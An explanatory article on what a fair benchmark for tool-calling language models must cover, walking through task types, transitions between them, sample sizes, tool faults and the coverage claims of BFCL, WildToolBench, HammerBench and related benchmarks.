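# What a fair benchmark for tool-calling language models must cover: multi-task requests, clarification, chat and changes of task type

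## How tool-calling models work and what a test of them records

A large language model produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather or reserve a train seat on its own. Tool calling is the usual solution. Developers give the model written descriptions of functions, which are small programs that fetch data or carry out an action. The model writes a request to run one of them, and ordinary software runs it. Tool calling is also called "function calling" or "tool use".

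Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a rule for scoring each one. A model's scores can differ widely between benchmarks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, compared results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025. It scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. On WildToolBench, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, it completed 5.9% of conversations without a mistake. Part of the gap arises because a WildToolBench conversation counts only if all four of its tasks are correct. GPT-5 got 49% of the individual tasks right, which is still far below 96.7%, though both figures are treated as measures of tool use. Which cases must a benchmark contain and grade correctly before we can read its score as a measure of a model's ability to serve users?

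### Descriptions, calls and results

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, says that a function description includes a name, a plain-language account of what the function does and when to use it, and a list of parameters. Parameters are the pieces of information the function takes, and each has a type, such as a string of text, a number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list. The developer marks some parameters as required. The others are optional, so the function can run without them.

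Suppose an assistant has two functions. One, `get_weather`, requires a location and a date, and optionally takes the units for the temperature. The other books trips, and its description might look like this in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "book_trip",
  "description": "Books a train and one hotel night for one traveller.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
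    "properties": {
      "destination": {"type": "string"},
      "departure_date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "hotel_stars": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["destination", "departure_date"]
  }
}
```

The last line matters for testing because it determines what the model must know before it may book anything. But OpenAI's "strict mode", which forces calls to fit the description exactly, makes developers list every parameter as required and mark the optional ones by allowing an empty value. A tester who reads only the "required" line of such a description will overestimate how much information is missing.

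These descriptions reach the model as text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. Because the model has only this text to rely on, a vague description can cause a bad call. When Claude, Anthropic's model, leaves out a required parameter, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to try again with a more detailed description.

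Now a user writes, "What is the weather in Beijing today?" The application sends this message to the model along with the two descriptions. The model answers with a tool call, a piece of structured output that names `get_weather` and gives Beijing and today's date as its arguments (the values for the parameters). The call has no effect until the application's own code reads it and queries a weather service. The application then adds the result, say "sunny, 25 degrees", to the conversation, with an identifier that came with the call so that the model can match results to calls when there are several. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either replies to the user or makes another call.

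In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) write a call as a pair, *c* = (*f*, *a*), where *f* is the function and *a* its arguments. Running the call returns an observation *o*. This notation lets a tester separate two kinds of error. A model that answers the Beijing question by calling `book_trip` has the wrong *f*, while one that calls `get_weather` for Nanjing has the right *f* but the wrong *a*.

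By default, the model decides whether to make no call, one call or several. Developers can change this setting to force a call on every request. Doing so would invalidate a test of judgement, because the model could neither ask a question nor answer directly.

### One conversation, four kinds of task

The user's next message is "How about Shanghai?" The correct response is a second call to `get_weather`, for Shanghai and for today. The message doesn't mention the weather or the date, so the model has to take both from the earlier conversation. Yu and colleagues give this exchange as an example of their editing. A language model had drafted the second question as a request for today's weather in Shanghai, and human annotators cut it to three words because the draft did not resemble natural dialogue.

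The user then writes, "Good. Book me a trip there." The destination is clear, but `book_trip` also requires a departure date, which the user hasn't given, so the model should ask when the user wants to leave. A model might instead wrongly reuse "today" from the weather questions. Reusing it was correct one message earlier, when the user plainly wanted the same day's weather for a second city, but asking about today's weather in Shanghai doesn't indicate that the user wants to leave today.

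Yu and colleagues used the same rule in their instructions for generating such tasks. Information counts as missing only when the model could not obtain the value even by inference. The rule is sensible, but the test-builder must still decide how much inference to allow, and two careful people could disagree about borderline cases.

Models sometimes guess details that the user left out. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's guide *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. According to the guide, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice the missing location and ask for it, while the smaller Claude Sonnet may fill in a location such as New York. A wrong guess does little harm here, but a wrongly guessed booking date can cost the user money.

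Suppose the user answers "Friday". The model can now call `book_trip` with Shanghai and Friday's date, and it reports the booking. The user then writes, "Thanks, that's perfect". The correct response is a short, friendly reply with no call, even though both functions are still available and the model has used them three times in a row. The tools stayed the same throughout the conversation, but the right behaviour changed with what the user wanted and how much of the needed information the model had.

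A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, including any tool calls in between. A *step* is one round of calling tools and reading their results within a turn, and calls that the model makes at the same time belong to the same step. A *task* is one thing the user wants done, and a *session* is the whole conversation. The session above has five turns but four tasks, because the trip took two turns. Three of the turns contain one step each (the two weather questions and the turn in which the user supplied the date), and the other two contain none. WildToolBench sessions are similar, with four tasks and an average of 5.27 turns.

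The sorting of tasks into four types comes from an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, who say "mission" for task, classify each one by what the model must do to complete it:

- **Single call.** One call is enough, as with Beijing and with Shanghai.
- **Several calls.** The conversation above has no such task, but the user could have written, "Book me a trip on Friday to whichever is warmer today, Beijing or Shanghai." The two weather calls are *parallel*, since neither needs the other's result. The booking is *serial*, since it needs both results. A task that contains both kinds is *mixed*.
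- **Clarification.** The model must ask the user for something that a call needs and that neither the conversation nor the tools supply, like the departure date.
- **Chat.** A plain reply is correct. The thank-you belongs here, and so does any question that the model can answer without its tools.

In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues also tie the types to the number of steps, *S*. Clarification and chat have *S* = 0, a single call has *S* = 1, and several calls have *S* > 1. This shorthand is convenient but imprecise. Two parallel calls fit into one step, so a task with several calls can also have *S* = 1, and counting calls is safer. *S* = 0 also covers both a clarifying question and a chat reply such as "you're welcome", although giving one when the other is needed would be a blunder.

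A *transition* is a change of task type between one task and the next. The Beijing and Shanghai requests are of the same type, so there is no transition between them. There is one between the Shanghai request and the trip request, and another between the trip request and the thanks. Four tasks can have at most three transitions. Each transition requires a *policy switch*, a change in how the model responds. At the trip request, for example, the model has to stop calling tools and ask for clarification.

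"Policy" here means a way of responding, whether by calling, asking or replying. The term comes from decision theory, where it means a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In some customer-service benchmarks, the same word means the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, gives the model a "domain policy", a document on how a shop or an airline handles requests. One line of it allows an order to be exchanged only after delivery. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the system prompt includes this document word for word. Both senses can apply in a single turn. In one of τ-bench's conversations, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The right policy in the first sense is then to make no change, explain why and offer to cancel and rebook.

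### The parts of a test case

A test case takes one point in such a conversation and specifies what should happen next. It consists of the conversation so far, the available tools, a reference answer and a grader.

For "How about Shanghai?", the conversation so far includes the Beijing question, the first call with its result, and the model's first reply, because the message makes no sense without them. The tools should include `book_trip` as well as `get_weather`, because a model with only one function to choose from cannot choose the wrong one. The reference answer is a single call to `get_weather` with Shanghai and today's date. The grader is the procedure that compares the model's output with the reference. Even in this simple case, it needs rules for whether "Shanghai, China" is as good as "Shanghai", and whether it matters that the model also filled in the optional units. Patil, Mao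 and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say the field had no standard benchmark before theirs because it is difficult to judge when a call is valid and to collect varied, realistic functions.

The reference answer for the trip request contains no call. It has to specify that the model asks for the departure date, or the grader will give full marks to any reply without a call. The reference answer also depends on the tools as much as on the conversation. If a developer made `departure_date` optional, so that the function picked the next free train, the correct response to "Book me a trip there" would change from a question to a call. Anyone who edits the function descriptions in a benchmark therefore has to recheck the reference answers.

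In τ-bench, the conversation unfolds during the test, with a second language model playing the customer, so each case stores a starting database and a private instruction for that customer instead of a finished transcript. In one case, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money. In the reference answer, the model changes the database only by returning the bottle, and it mentions two sums of money to her. The grader checks the final database and searches the model's messages for the two sums, so the conversation can take any course that leads to that result.

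In a January 2026 post on evaluating agents, Anthropic calls one attempt at a test case a *trial* and recommends running several, because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including the tool calls, intermediate results and final reply. Anthropic uses "task" for the whole test case, so readers comparing publications have to check which sense is meant. The grader assigns marks based on the transcript, and the benchmark adds them up.

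WildToolBench scores a model in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of its 1,024 tasks that the model gets right, and *session accuracy* is the share of its 256 sessions in which the model gets all four tasks right. A single fault can affect the two scores very differently. If a model answers both weather questions correctly and replies politely to the thanks, but books the Shanghai trip for today without asking, its task accuracy on this session is 75% and its session accuracy is zero.

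## Listing the cases a benchmark must contain

"Realistic use" is too vague to build a test from. A benchmark designer has to break it down into features that vary between conversations, such as each task's type and its place in the session, and then decide which combinations to include. The four task types are a good place to start.

Multi-Mission Tool Bench, from April 2025, extends these cases to whole sessions. Its 1,024 entries are divided into four groups of 256, with one, two, three or four tasks per entry, for 2,560 tasks in total. Yu and colleagues chose the sequence of task types for each entry before writing it. They instructed a language model playing the user to write requests of the required type, then selected and refined its drafts. They also divided tasks that need several calls into serial, parallel and mixed ones, but the sequences record only that a task needs several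 calls.

Each task type covers cases that a model might handle differently. The instructions for the "planner", the role that decided on the right response while the researchers generated their data, list some of these cases. Chat includes requests that no available tool fits. If the tools cover only the population of Denmark and the user asks about Sweden, the model should answer from its own knowledge, or decline if it can't. A model may reply well to a thank-you and still send the question about Sweden to the Danish tool. Clarification covers missing values, incomplete values (half of an IP address), identifiers that the model cannot work out from a product's name, and users who answer the model's question but again leave something out. The benchmark needs to list such cases separately, because otherwise thank-you messages alone could fill the quota of chat tasks.

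### What the number of sessions allows a tester to conclude

Each task can be any of the four types, so *N* tasks can form 4^*N* sequences. One task gives 4 sequences, two give 16, three give 64 and four give 256. Each group in Multi-Mission Tool Bench has 256 entries, so an even spread would put 64 entries on each one-task sequence, 16 on each two-task sequence, 4 on each three-task sequence and one on each four-task sequence.

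A four-task session contains three pairs of neighbouring tasks, so 256 sessions, one for each sequence of types, contain 768 pairs. Going from a call to chat is different from going from chat to a call, so the four types form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs. Each ordered pair occurs 768 / 16 = 48 times. Twelve of the 16 change the type, which makes 576 transitions, and the other four repeat it.

The table below shows how much evidence this design provides. The last column is the margin of error, at 95% confidence, for a model that gets half of the examples right.

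| What the tester wants to score | Examples | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence of four types | 1 | too few to estimate |
| One ordered pair at one place in the session | 16 | ±25 |
| One ordered pair anywhere | 48 | ±14 |
| One type at one place in the session | 64 | ±12 |
| One type anywhere | 256 | ±6 |

(The last margin is a little optimistic, because one session can contribute several tasks of the same type.)

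With one session per sequence, a tester can confirm that the benchmark covers every order of task types, but can't tell which orders are hard. If a model fails the session that runs clarification, chat, several calls, single call, the cause may be the order, an ambiguous tool description or an unusual subject, and there is no second session in the same order to compare. Forty-eight examples of the same transition, with different subjects and tools, average out much of this variation. That is enough to detect a 30-point difference between two kinds of transition, but not a 5-point one.

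Each pair also occurs 16 times between the first and second tasks, 16 times between the second and third, and 16 times between the third and fourth, so a tester can compare kinds of transition without worrying that one tends to come later. Complete coverage does not balance the number of transitions per session. Of the 256 sequences, 4 contain no transition, 36 contain one, 108 contain two and 108 contain three. Any score for sessions without a transition is therefore based on four sessions, each repeating a single task type.

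A fifth task would raise the number of sequences to 1,024, and a tenth to 1,048,576. Yu and colleagues stopped at four tasks partly because of this growth, and partly because accuracy already fell so quickly within four that they saw no immediate need for more. They were judging models from 2024 and early 2025, and tests of stronger models may well need longer sessions.

The tester has to sample sessions of five or ten tasks, but a good sample can keep most of the balance. For five-task sessions, the tester can number the task types 0 to 3, use every possible sequence for the first four tasks, and choose the fifth so that the five numbers add up to a multiple of four. This takes 256 sessions instead of 1,024. Every ordered pair still occurs 64 times, and equally often at each place in the session. Statisticians call this a fractional factorial design. For ten-task sessions, random sequences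 are enough if the aim is to study pairs, since 86 sessions contain 774 pairs, or about 48 of each kind. They cover only a tiny part of the million possible sequences, so the tester cannot claim to have tried every order.

### Three features from user logs

WildToolBench, the successor that the group presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 256 sessions of four tasks each and uses 618 different tools in total. Yu and colleagues report that they analysed a large collection of user logs and found three features that earlier benchmarks neglect. Users combine several simple requests in one message, such as asking about the weather in several cities while planning a trip. They leave out information that the conversation already contains. They also move freely between new tasks, follow-up questions, explanations and casual chat.

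The list already covers combined requests as tasks that need several calls, and changes of task type are a property of the sequence of tasks. Omitted information is a separate feature, because a task of any type can depend on an earlier turn. WildToolBench includes three forms of it. A message may give only part of what the model needs, with the rest in an earlier turn. It may refer back with a pronoun or an ellipsis, as "How about Shanghai?" does. Or the missing information may be more than two turns back. In an example from the benchmark's documentation, Yu and colleagues show a user who receives a list of five wallpapers and then asks who uploaded the third. To make the call, the model must first find that picture's ID number in its own earlier reply.

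Every task after the first depends on the earlier conversation in one of these ways. This makes the sessions more coherent, but if a model does worse on fourth tasks than on first tasks, a tester cannot tell whether the cause is the length of the conversation or the information missing from the request. Self-contained later tasks would help separate the two and would be easy to add, such as a complete request to convert 200 euros into yuan after the Shanghai booking. Tasks that need information from more than two turns back cannot appear before the fourth turn, so in short sessions they all come near the end. Longer sessions would let a tester separate the effect of how far back the information is from the effect of how late the task comes.

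The published scores suggest that WildToolBench reuses much of the older benchmark's four-task group. In both benchmarks, the accuracies fit 157 parallel, 84 mixed and 16 serial tasks. (For example, one model's 54.14% on parallel tasks is 85 out of 157.) These counts add up to 257, so both benchmarks have one more than the expected 256 several-call tasks. The partial-credit scores for serial and mixed tasks also fit a total of 597 tool calls in both. Both draw on the same 400 public lists of tools, and one of the prompts for generating tasks is the same text with "mission" changed to "task".

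New sessions written to an old plan could have the same number of tasks of each type, but they would be very unlikely to have the same number of calls. Comparing the two released datasets session by session would show whether the sessions overlap and how far the wording has changed. If they do overlap, a model's scores on the two benchmarks are not independent evidence, and models trained after April 2025 may have seen versions of the newer benchmark's tasks. The link to user logs would also be weaker than it appears, because Yu and colleagues said in 2025 that they started from a sample of tools, and in 2026 that they started from scenarios based on logs.

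Equal numbers of each task type don't prove that a benchmark covers every sequence of types. Yu and colleagues describe WildToolBench as able to cover every combination, and its scores fit 256 tasks of each type, as they would if each of the 256 sequences occurred once. A set with only four different sequences, each starting with a different type, could have the same counts. Anyone relying on the 48 examples per pair should first count the sequences in the data file.

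The several-call tasks are split unevenly. With 16 serial tasks, each one moves the serial score by more than six points. A builder who wants to draw conclusions about serial, parallel and mixed tasks should treat them as separate types from the start. That makes six types and 6^4 = 1,296 four-task sequences, which is another reason to sample them.

### Equal shares of each type and real usage

Yu and colleagues say that the four task types in WildToolBench are balanced and that the benchmark follows the same distribution as real logs. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different things. The subjects of the scenarios can resemble those in the logs, because a language model generated the scenarios using samples from the logs as examples. The mix of task types cannot match the logs unless users happen to send all four types in equal numbers, which seems unlikely for most services.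 Including every sequence of task types also means that the type changes in 576 of the 768 neighbouring pairs (75%), however often real users switch.

Equal shares are still a sensible choice for finding weaknesses. If only 5% of real tasks need clarification, a representative sample of 1,024 tasks would contain about 51 of them, too few for a precise score. A tester can instead build the benchmark with equal shares, then weight each type's accuracy by its share of real traffic. For example, a model that gets 90% of chat tasks, 60% of single calls, 40% of several-call tasks and 30% of clarifications right has a plain average of 55%. For a service whose traffic is 30% chat, 50% single calls, 15% several calls and 5% clarifications, its weighted average is 64.5%.

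This correction works less well for session accuracy, because the weights have to apply to whole sequences, and a sequence that is very common in practice, perhaps three single calls and a thank-you, is represented by only one session. To estimate how often real conversations succeed from start to finish, a builder needs a second set of sessions, sampled in the proportions found in the logs.

### Varying the wording, the tools and their reliability

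The list so far describes what users want. The same request can also be worded differently, come with different tools, or arrive when a tool is broken. A tester should vary these conditions separately from the task type, by running the same case with and without a single change. Any difference in the score beyond the usual variation between runs is then due to that change.

Such a change can accidentally alter the correct response. Expanding "How about Shanghai?" into a full question removes the need to look back in the conversation. Adding a calendar tool next to `book_trip` may let the model look up the departure date, so a clarifying question is no longer the best reply. As with edits to function descriptions, the tester should recheck the reference answers and keep only the pairs of cases that still test the same thing.

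In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor (2025) extended part of BFCL, the Berkeley benchmark, with natural rewordings of its requests and with tools related in meaning to the existing ones. They tested the best-performing models of the time and found critical weaknesses in existing evaluation methods. A model may copy a reworded phrase such as "the city of Shanghai" into its call and fail only because the grader is strict, so a tester should read a sample of the failures before concluding that the model is sensitive to wording.

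Spelling mistakes are easier to produce in bulk. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes changes to all 2,501 items in its version of BFCL. One change misspells about one in five words of four or more letters in each request by swapping, replacing, dropping or doubling letters. The correct call stays the same.

The same work shows how similar two tools can be. One BFCL item includes a function that retrieves a religion's core beliefs and practices and another that retrieves its origin and founder. The correct answer calls the second function for Buddhism. In one version, the functions have neutral names, `function_01` and `function_02`, so the model has to choose by their descriptions. In another, each function has a price and the user asks for the cheaper one. This is a new task because the price now determines the right answer, so its results should be reported separately from those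 for renamed tools. The main finding of *One Task, Many Interfaces* is that models become more robust when they are trained to behave consistently across different interfaces for the same task.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks that each contain one of five types of tool fault. Most other benchmarks assume that tools work as described. Every ToolBench-X task requires several calls, which are serial in 378 tasks, parallel in 358 and mixed in 370. The weather examples in this table are invented, and the last column averages the published accuracies of the twelve models tested.

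| Fault | What it might look like with a weather tool | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The temperature arrives inside an extra layer of data, with a unit attached | 58% |
| Specification drift | The description promises Celsius, but the tool now returns Fahrenheit | 42% |
| Execution failure | The call arrives, but the service times out | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two weather services disagree, or one returns an incomplete forecast | 32% |
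| Invocation error | The model gives a date, but the connecting software drops it | 26% |

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. These are models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

The scores are low even though every task remains solvable. Tian and colleagues left at least one way to reach the correct answer in each task, such as trying again, using another tool or converting a result to the expected form. Without this rule, a low score could mean that the task had become impossible.

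Low scores with faulty tools do not show how much harm the faults do, since some tasks might be hard with working tools too. Tian and colleagues therefore measure the difference *V*(*P*₀) − *V*(*P*ₕ), where *V* is the model's performance, *P*₀ describes how the tools respond when they work, and *P*ₕ describes how they respond with a fault. They ran five models on the same 200 tasks with working and with faulty tools. The faults lowered the models' performance by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points.

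The comparison between types of fault is weaker evidence. Tian and colleagues used each fault only in tasks whose structure suited it, so invocation errors and output drift were tested on different sets of tasks, and part of the gap between 26% and 58% may come from that difference. A builder who wants to rank faults by difficulty should choose tasks that suit several faults and run each task with each of them.

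Tian and colleagues also tried two ways of helping models that had failed a task. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 53.5% with the extra rounds and 77.5% with the explanation. The models could evidently make many of the repairs once they knew what the problem was. Without help, they most often called the same tool again after the first failure, which helps with a temporary outage but not with a changed unit. In normal use nobody supplies such an explanation, so the higher scores help show that the models are weak at diagnosing problems but don't predict how well they will serve users.

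ToolBench-X leaves out faults that cannot be repaired. Services sometimes stay down, and the correct response is then to tell the user that the booking did not go through. A benchmark needs some of these cases, with an honest report of the failure as the reference answer, because a model trained or selected only on repairable faults might keep trying indefinitely or invent a result. A few chat tasks can serve as a control, since the model has no reason to call a tool in them and tool faults should not affect the result.

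Running every session under every combination of the three changes (new wording, extra tools and faulty tools) would multiply the number of runs by eight. Making one change at a time multiplies it by four, and using a balanced subset of sessions reduces it further. The summing rule for five-task sessions also works for four-task sessions. The first three types can be anything, and the sum determines the fourth. This gives 64 sessions with 12 examples of each ordered pair of types. Running each session once unchanged and once with each change takes 256 runs, as many as one pass through WildToolBench.

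## Checking which cases existing benchmarks contain

Published benchmarks already contain some of the cases on this list, and reusing them takes less work than writing new ones. Category names are a poor guide to what the categories contain, so a builder has to read the cases and the rules for marking them. Besides containing examples of a case, a benchmark must have rules that let the model respond correctly, and it must score that kind of case separately, because an average would hide the result.

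### Four versions of BFCL

Patil and colleagues describe BFCL as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. It has changed so much since 2024 that a BFCL score means little without a version number. Gorilla, the Berkeley project that maintains the benchmark, lists each version's additions on its software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Version 1 had simple, multiple and parallel calls, all in a single turn. Version 2 added "live" cases contributed by companies and open-source developers. Version 3 added conversations with several turns and steps. In July 2025 Gorilla announced version 4, which added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity (how much a model's accuracy depends on the format of its instructions and calls).

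BFCL version 4 still includes the earlier kinds of cases. *BFCL-v4*, part of the manual for the benchmarking tool EvalScope, gives a total of 5,106 cases. It also gives the formula for the overall score, which excludes format sensitivity.

| Part of version 4 | Cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 200 web search, 465 memory | 40% |
| Multi-turn | 200 base, 200 missing function, 200 missing parameter, 200 long context | 30% |
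| Live | 258 simple, 1,053 multiple, 16 parallel, 24 parallel multiple | 10% |
| Non-live | 550 simple, 200 multiple, 200 parallel, 200 parallel multiple | 10% |
| Hallucination | 1,124 requests that no available function fits | 10% |
| Live relevance | 16 | not counted |

The word "multiple" is easy to misread, because it means that the model has several functions to choose from, while the correct answer is still one call. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* uses *T* for the set of functions on offer, *C* for the set of calls required and *E* for the set of dependencies between calls. A multiple case has |*T*| > 1 and |*C*| = 1. A parallel case has |*C*| > 1, and a parallel multiple case has both |*T*| > 1 and |*C*| > 1. *E* is empty in all of these groups, so no call needs the result of another. In a typical parallel case, according to *Compositional Reasoning in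 Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the user asks for the weather in several cities, and the model calls the same function once for each.

Specialists get this wrong too. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which compares ways of letting models call tools, describes the simple and multiple categories as tests of "single-call and multi-call accuracy". The mistake matters most for the live data, where reading "multiple" as "several calls" would imply that 1,093 of the 1,351 cases (81%) need more than one call, when only 40 (3%) do. The paper's "BFCL v4" results show a second problem with labels, since they come from 309 cases in eight single-turn categories and include none of the conversations, web searches or memory tasks that set the later versions apart.

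If live requests are typical, people rarely ask for several things at once. But in the user logs behind WildToolBench, users tended to combine requests. The difference may arise because people who contribute test cases to a research project don't necessarily write as they would to an assistant.

Forty cases are also too few for a precise measurement. For the 16 live parallel cases, the margin of error is about ±25 points. A builder can't use BFCL to find out how models handle contributed requests that need several calls.

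The hallucination cases cover part of what the list calls chat. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function calculates body mass index. The expected answer is an empty set of calls, so a model that works out the area (25 square metres) gets the same mark as one that replies with nonsense. Most of these cases are single requests with an unsuitable function, unlike a thank-you at the end of a conversation in which the model has just made three calls.

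Version 3's conversations come closest to the sessions on the list. They run in simulated systems, such as a file system, a social network and a support desk. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains the four groups. The base group has ordinary conversations. In the missing-function group, a tool the model needs is absent at first and appears later. In the missing-parameter group, the user's first message lacks a key detail, so the model has to ask for it. The long-context group adds large amounts of irrelevant data, such as long files and directory listings.

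*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) treats these 800 tasks as 200 underlying tasks with four variants each, and keeps all four variants of a task on the same side of its split between training and test data. The agentic part also seems to reuse questions. By EvalScope's figures, the average, minimum and maximum prompt lengths are identical across the two web search groups, and also across the three memory groups. The groups probably repeat the same 100 web search questions and 155 memory questions under different conditions. If so, about 455 underlying items determine 70% of the overall score.

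A sample run in EvalScope's manual shows how the weights work. Qwen-plus, a Chinese model, attempted up to ten cases from each group and scored 35.84% on the agentic part, 37.5% on multi-turn, 85% on live, 85% on non-live and 95% on hallucination:

0.4 × 35.84 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95) = 52.09

Ten cases per group are too few to measure Qwen-plus well, but they show that the four multi-turn groups count equally. The missing-parameter group therefore makes up 7.5% of the total. A model that failed every task in that group could still score 92.5% overall, so anyone interested in clarification needs to check the group's own result. That result also depends on how the model handles the rest of the conversation, because a task counts as correct only if the checks on the stored data and on the responses pass at every turn.

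### Benchmarks built around conversations

In τ-bench, the model serves a simulated customer, so questions and refusals come up as it works. A customer like Mei Davis also makes several requests in one conversation. But the grader checks results and gives no separate credit for a well-chosen question, so the score doesn't show how often the model asked when it should have. τ²-bench adds a telecom desk where the customer can also operate tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) points out. This introduces a case that the four task types leave out, in which the model should tell the user to do something, such as restart a phone, because only the user has the tool for it.

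ToolSandbox also uses a simulated user, and has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios. Hwang and colleagues write that the scenarios include distracting tools, actions that work only after another action has changed the state of the system, and values that the model must convert into the form a tool accepts. In another group of scenarios, a necessary tool is missing and the model should recognise that it cannot do what the user wants. These are harder than BFCL's hallucination cases because the remaining tools may look useful. However, Hwang and colleagues found runs in which the model called an irrelevant tool in such a scenario and still passed, because the scoring did not list that tool as a forbidden action.

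ACEBench, by Chen and colleagues (2025), has 2,000 entries in English and Chinese, according to *FAMA* (2026), a paper on helping models recover from tool-use failures. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) lists its three categories as Normal, Special and Agent. Normal includes single-turn requests, multi-turn requests and a group with similar functions. Special contains ambiguous or incomplete instructions. Only Agent tests long pieces of work in conversation with a user, and its 50 tasks give a margin of error of about ±14 points. The total number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how precisely ACEBench measures that kind of work.

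*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the phone maker Oppo and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is based on the functions of popular phone apps and the logs of a phone assistant. In those logs, 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens (words or parts of words). Requests that short often leave something out, so the benchmark has 3,240 single-turn requests with missing details and 2,116 complete ones. This makes it look like the best available test of clarification.

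HammerBench doesn't show whether a model would ask a sensible question, because its instructions forbid the model to ask. When a user writes, "Share the traffic violation information in Portland", the correct answer is a call with "Portland" as the city and empty text for the recipient, the licence plate, the date and the means of sending. Ordinary software then compares the call with the function description and works out what to ask. Wang and colleagues support this design with a comparison of two versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which people judged 100 conversations. The version trained to write incomplete calls completed 84% of the tasks, and the version trained to ask its own questions completed 68%. One small model is weak evidence for a general rule, and most applications described so far in this field rely on the model to ask. For those applications, HammerBench only measures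 whether a model leaves missing values empty or invents them.

HammerBench has better coverage of what happens after the model asks a question. Its 2,310 question-and-answer conversations include users who answer only one of several questions and users who volunteer more than the model asked for. In 1,462 cases, the user corrects a detail before the call, and in 1,066 the user changes one afterwards and expects the rest to stay the same. The later changes are similar to "How about Shanghai?" One model found a route from People's Square to Hongqiao airport but did not keep the starting point when the user named a new destination. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got through 68.5% of the turns in ordinary conversations before its first error, but 56.5% when the user changed a detail after the call.

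HammerBench also has 1,098 cases in which the user switches to a different request partway through a task, for example asking to set an alarm while buying a train ticket. The model passes if it ends the session, because a new session with other tools is meant to handle the alarm. These cases test whether the model notices the change, but not whether it can handle the new request with the old conversation still in its context.

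### Testing the published coverage tables

The most specific claims about gaps in BFCL come from two tables by the Tencent group, which was presenting its own benchmarks as the remedy. In the *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* paper, Yu and colleagues report that BFCL version 3 covers 39.7% of the possible combinations of task types and that 15.7% of its tasks are "related", meaning they depend on earlier ones. They give their own benchmark 100% on both measures. The WildToolBench paper repeats the two BFCL figures under new column headings.

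Yu and colleagues define the first figure in terms of a "four-mission" space, which sounds like the 256 sequences of four tasks. The arithmetic does not allow that. With 256 sequences, 101 would be 39.5% and 102 would be 39.8%. The figure does fit if shorter sequences count as well:

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340, and 135 / 340 = 39.7%

The entries for BFCL versions 1 and 2 confirm this reading. The table lists three task types and no conversations for them, and their 0.9% matches 3 / 340. By the same rule, τ-bench, ToolBench and three others with ticks for single calls and several calls should have 2 / 340, or 0.6%. The table has 0.0% for all five. The error is small, but it means Yu and colleagues did not apply one rule to every row.

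In the WildToolBench table, the column with the 39.7% is called "User Instruction Transition%", but it does not measure the share of neighbouring tasks that differ in type, as a reader would naturally assume. If it did, WildToolBench's own 100% would be impossible, because a set that covers every sequence repeats a type in a quarter of its neighbouring pairs. The figure for BFCL versions 1 and 2 has also dropped from 0.9% to 0.0%, although their contents are the same.

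The 15.7% is harder to check, because Yu and colleagues publish the percentage without the counts. The 100% for their own benchmark can't be a share of all tasks, because the first task in a session has nothing to depend on. If the 15.7% is on the same scale, it is presumably also a share of later tasks. It may also miss one kind of dependence. Suppose a user asks the model to create a file, `report.txt`, and then to sort `report.txt`. The second message contains all the information the call needs, but the call will fail if the model got the first task wrong. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on version 3's conversations, says that one purpose of those conversations is handling such changes of state.

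Both tables wrongly have a cross for BFCL version 3 under serial calls. In the text of the WildToolBench paper, Yu and colleagues credit version 3 with assessing "sequential multi-step capabilities", and Patil and colleagues say that BFCL evaluates serial calls. In an example from the EngGPT2 comparison, the model lists the files in a folder and then reads the correct one. The second call needs the first one's result, because the model can't choose the file before it has seen the list. The crosses would be right for versions 1 and 2, where all calls are independent, and perhaps Yu and colleagues carried them over from those versions.

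The mistake also casts doubt on the 39.7%, which depends on the type label given to each BFCL task. If the labellers overlooked serial work, they may have counted some tasks with several calls as single calls, and the count of 135 sequences would then be wrong. Nobody can say whether it would be too high or too low without labelling the conversations again.

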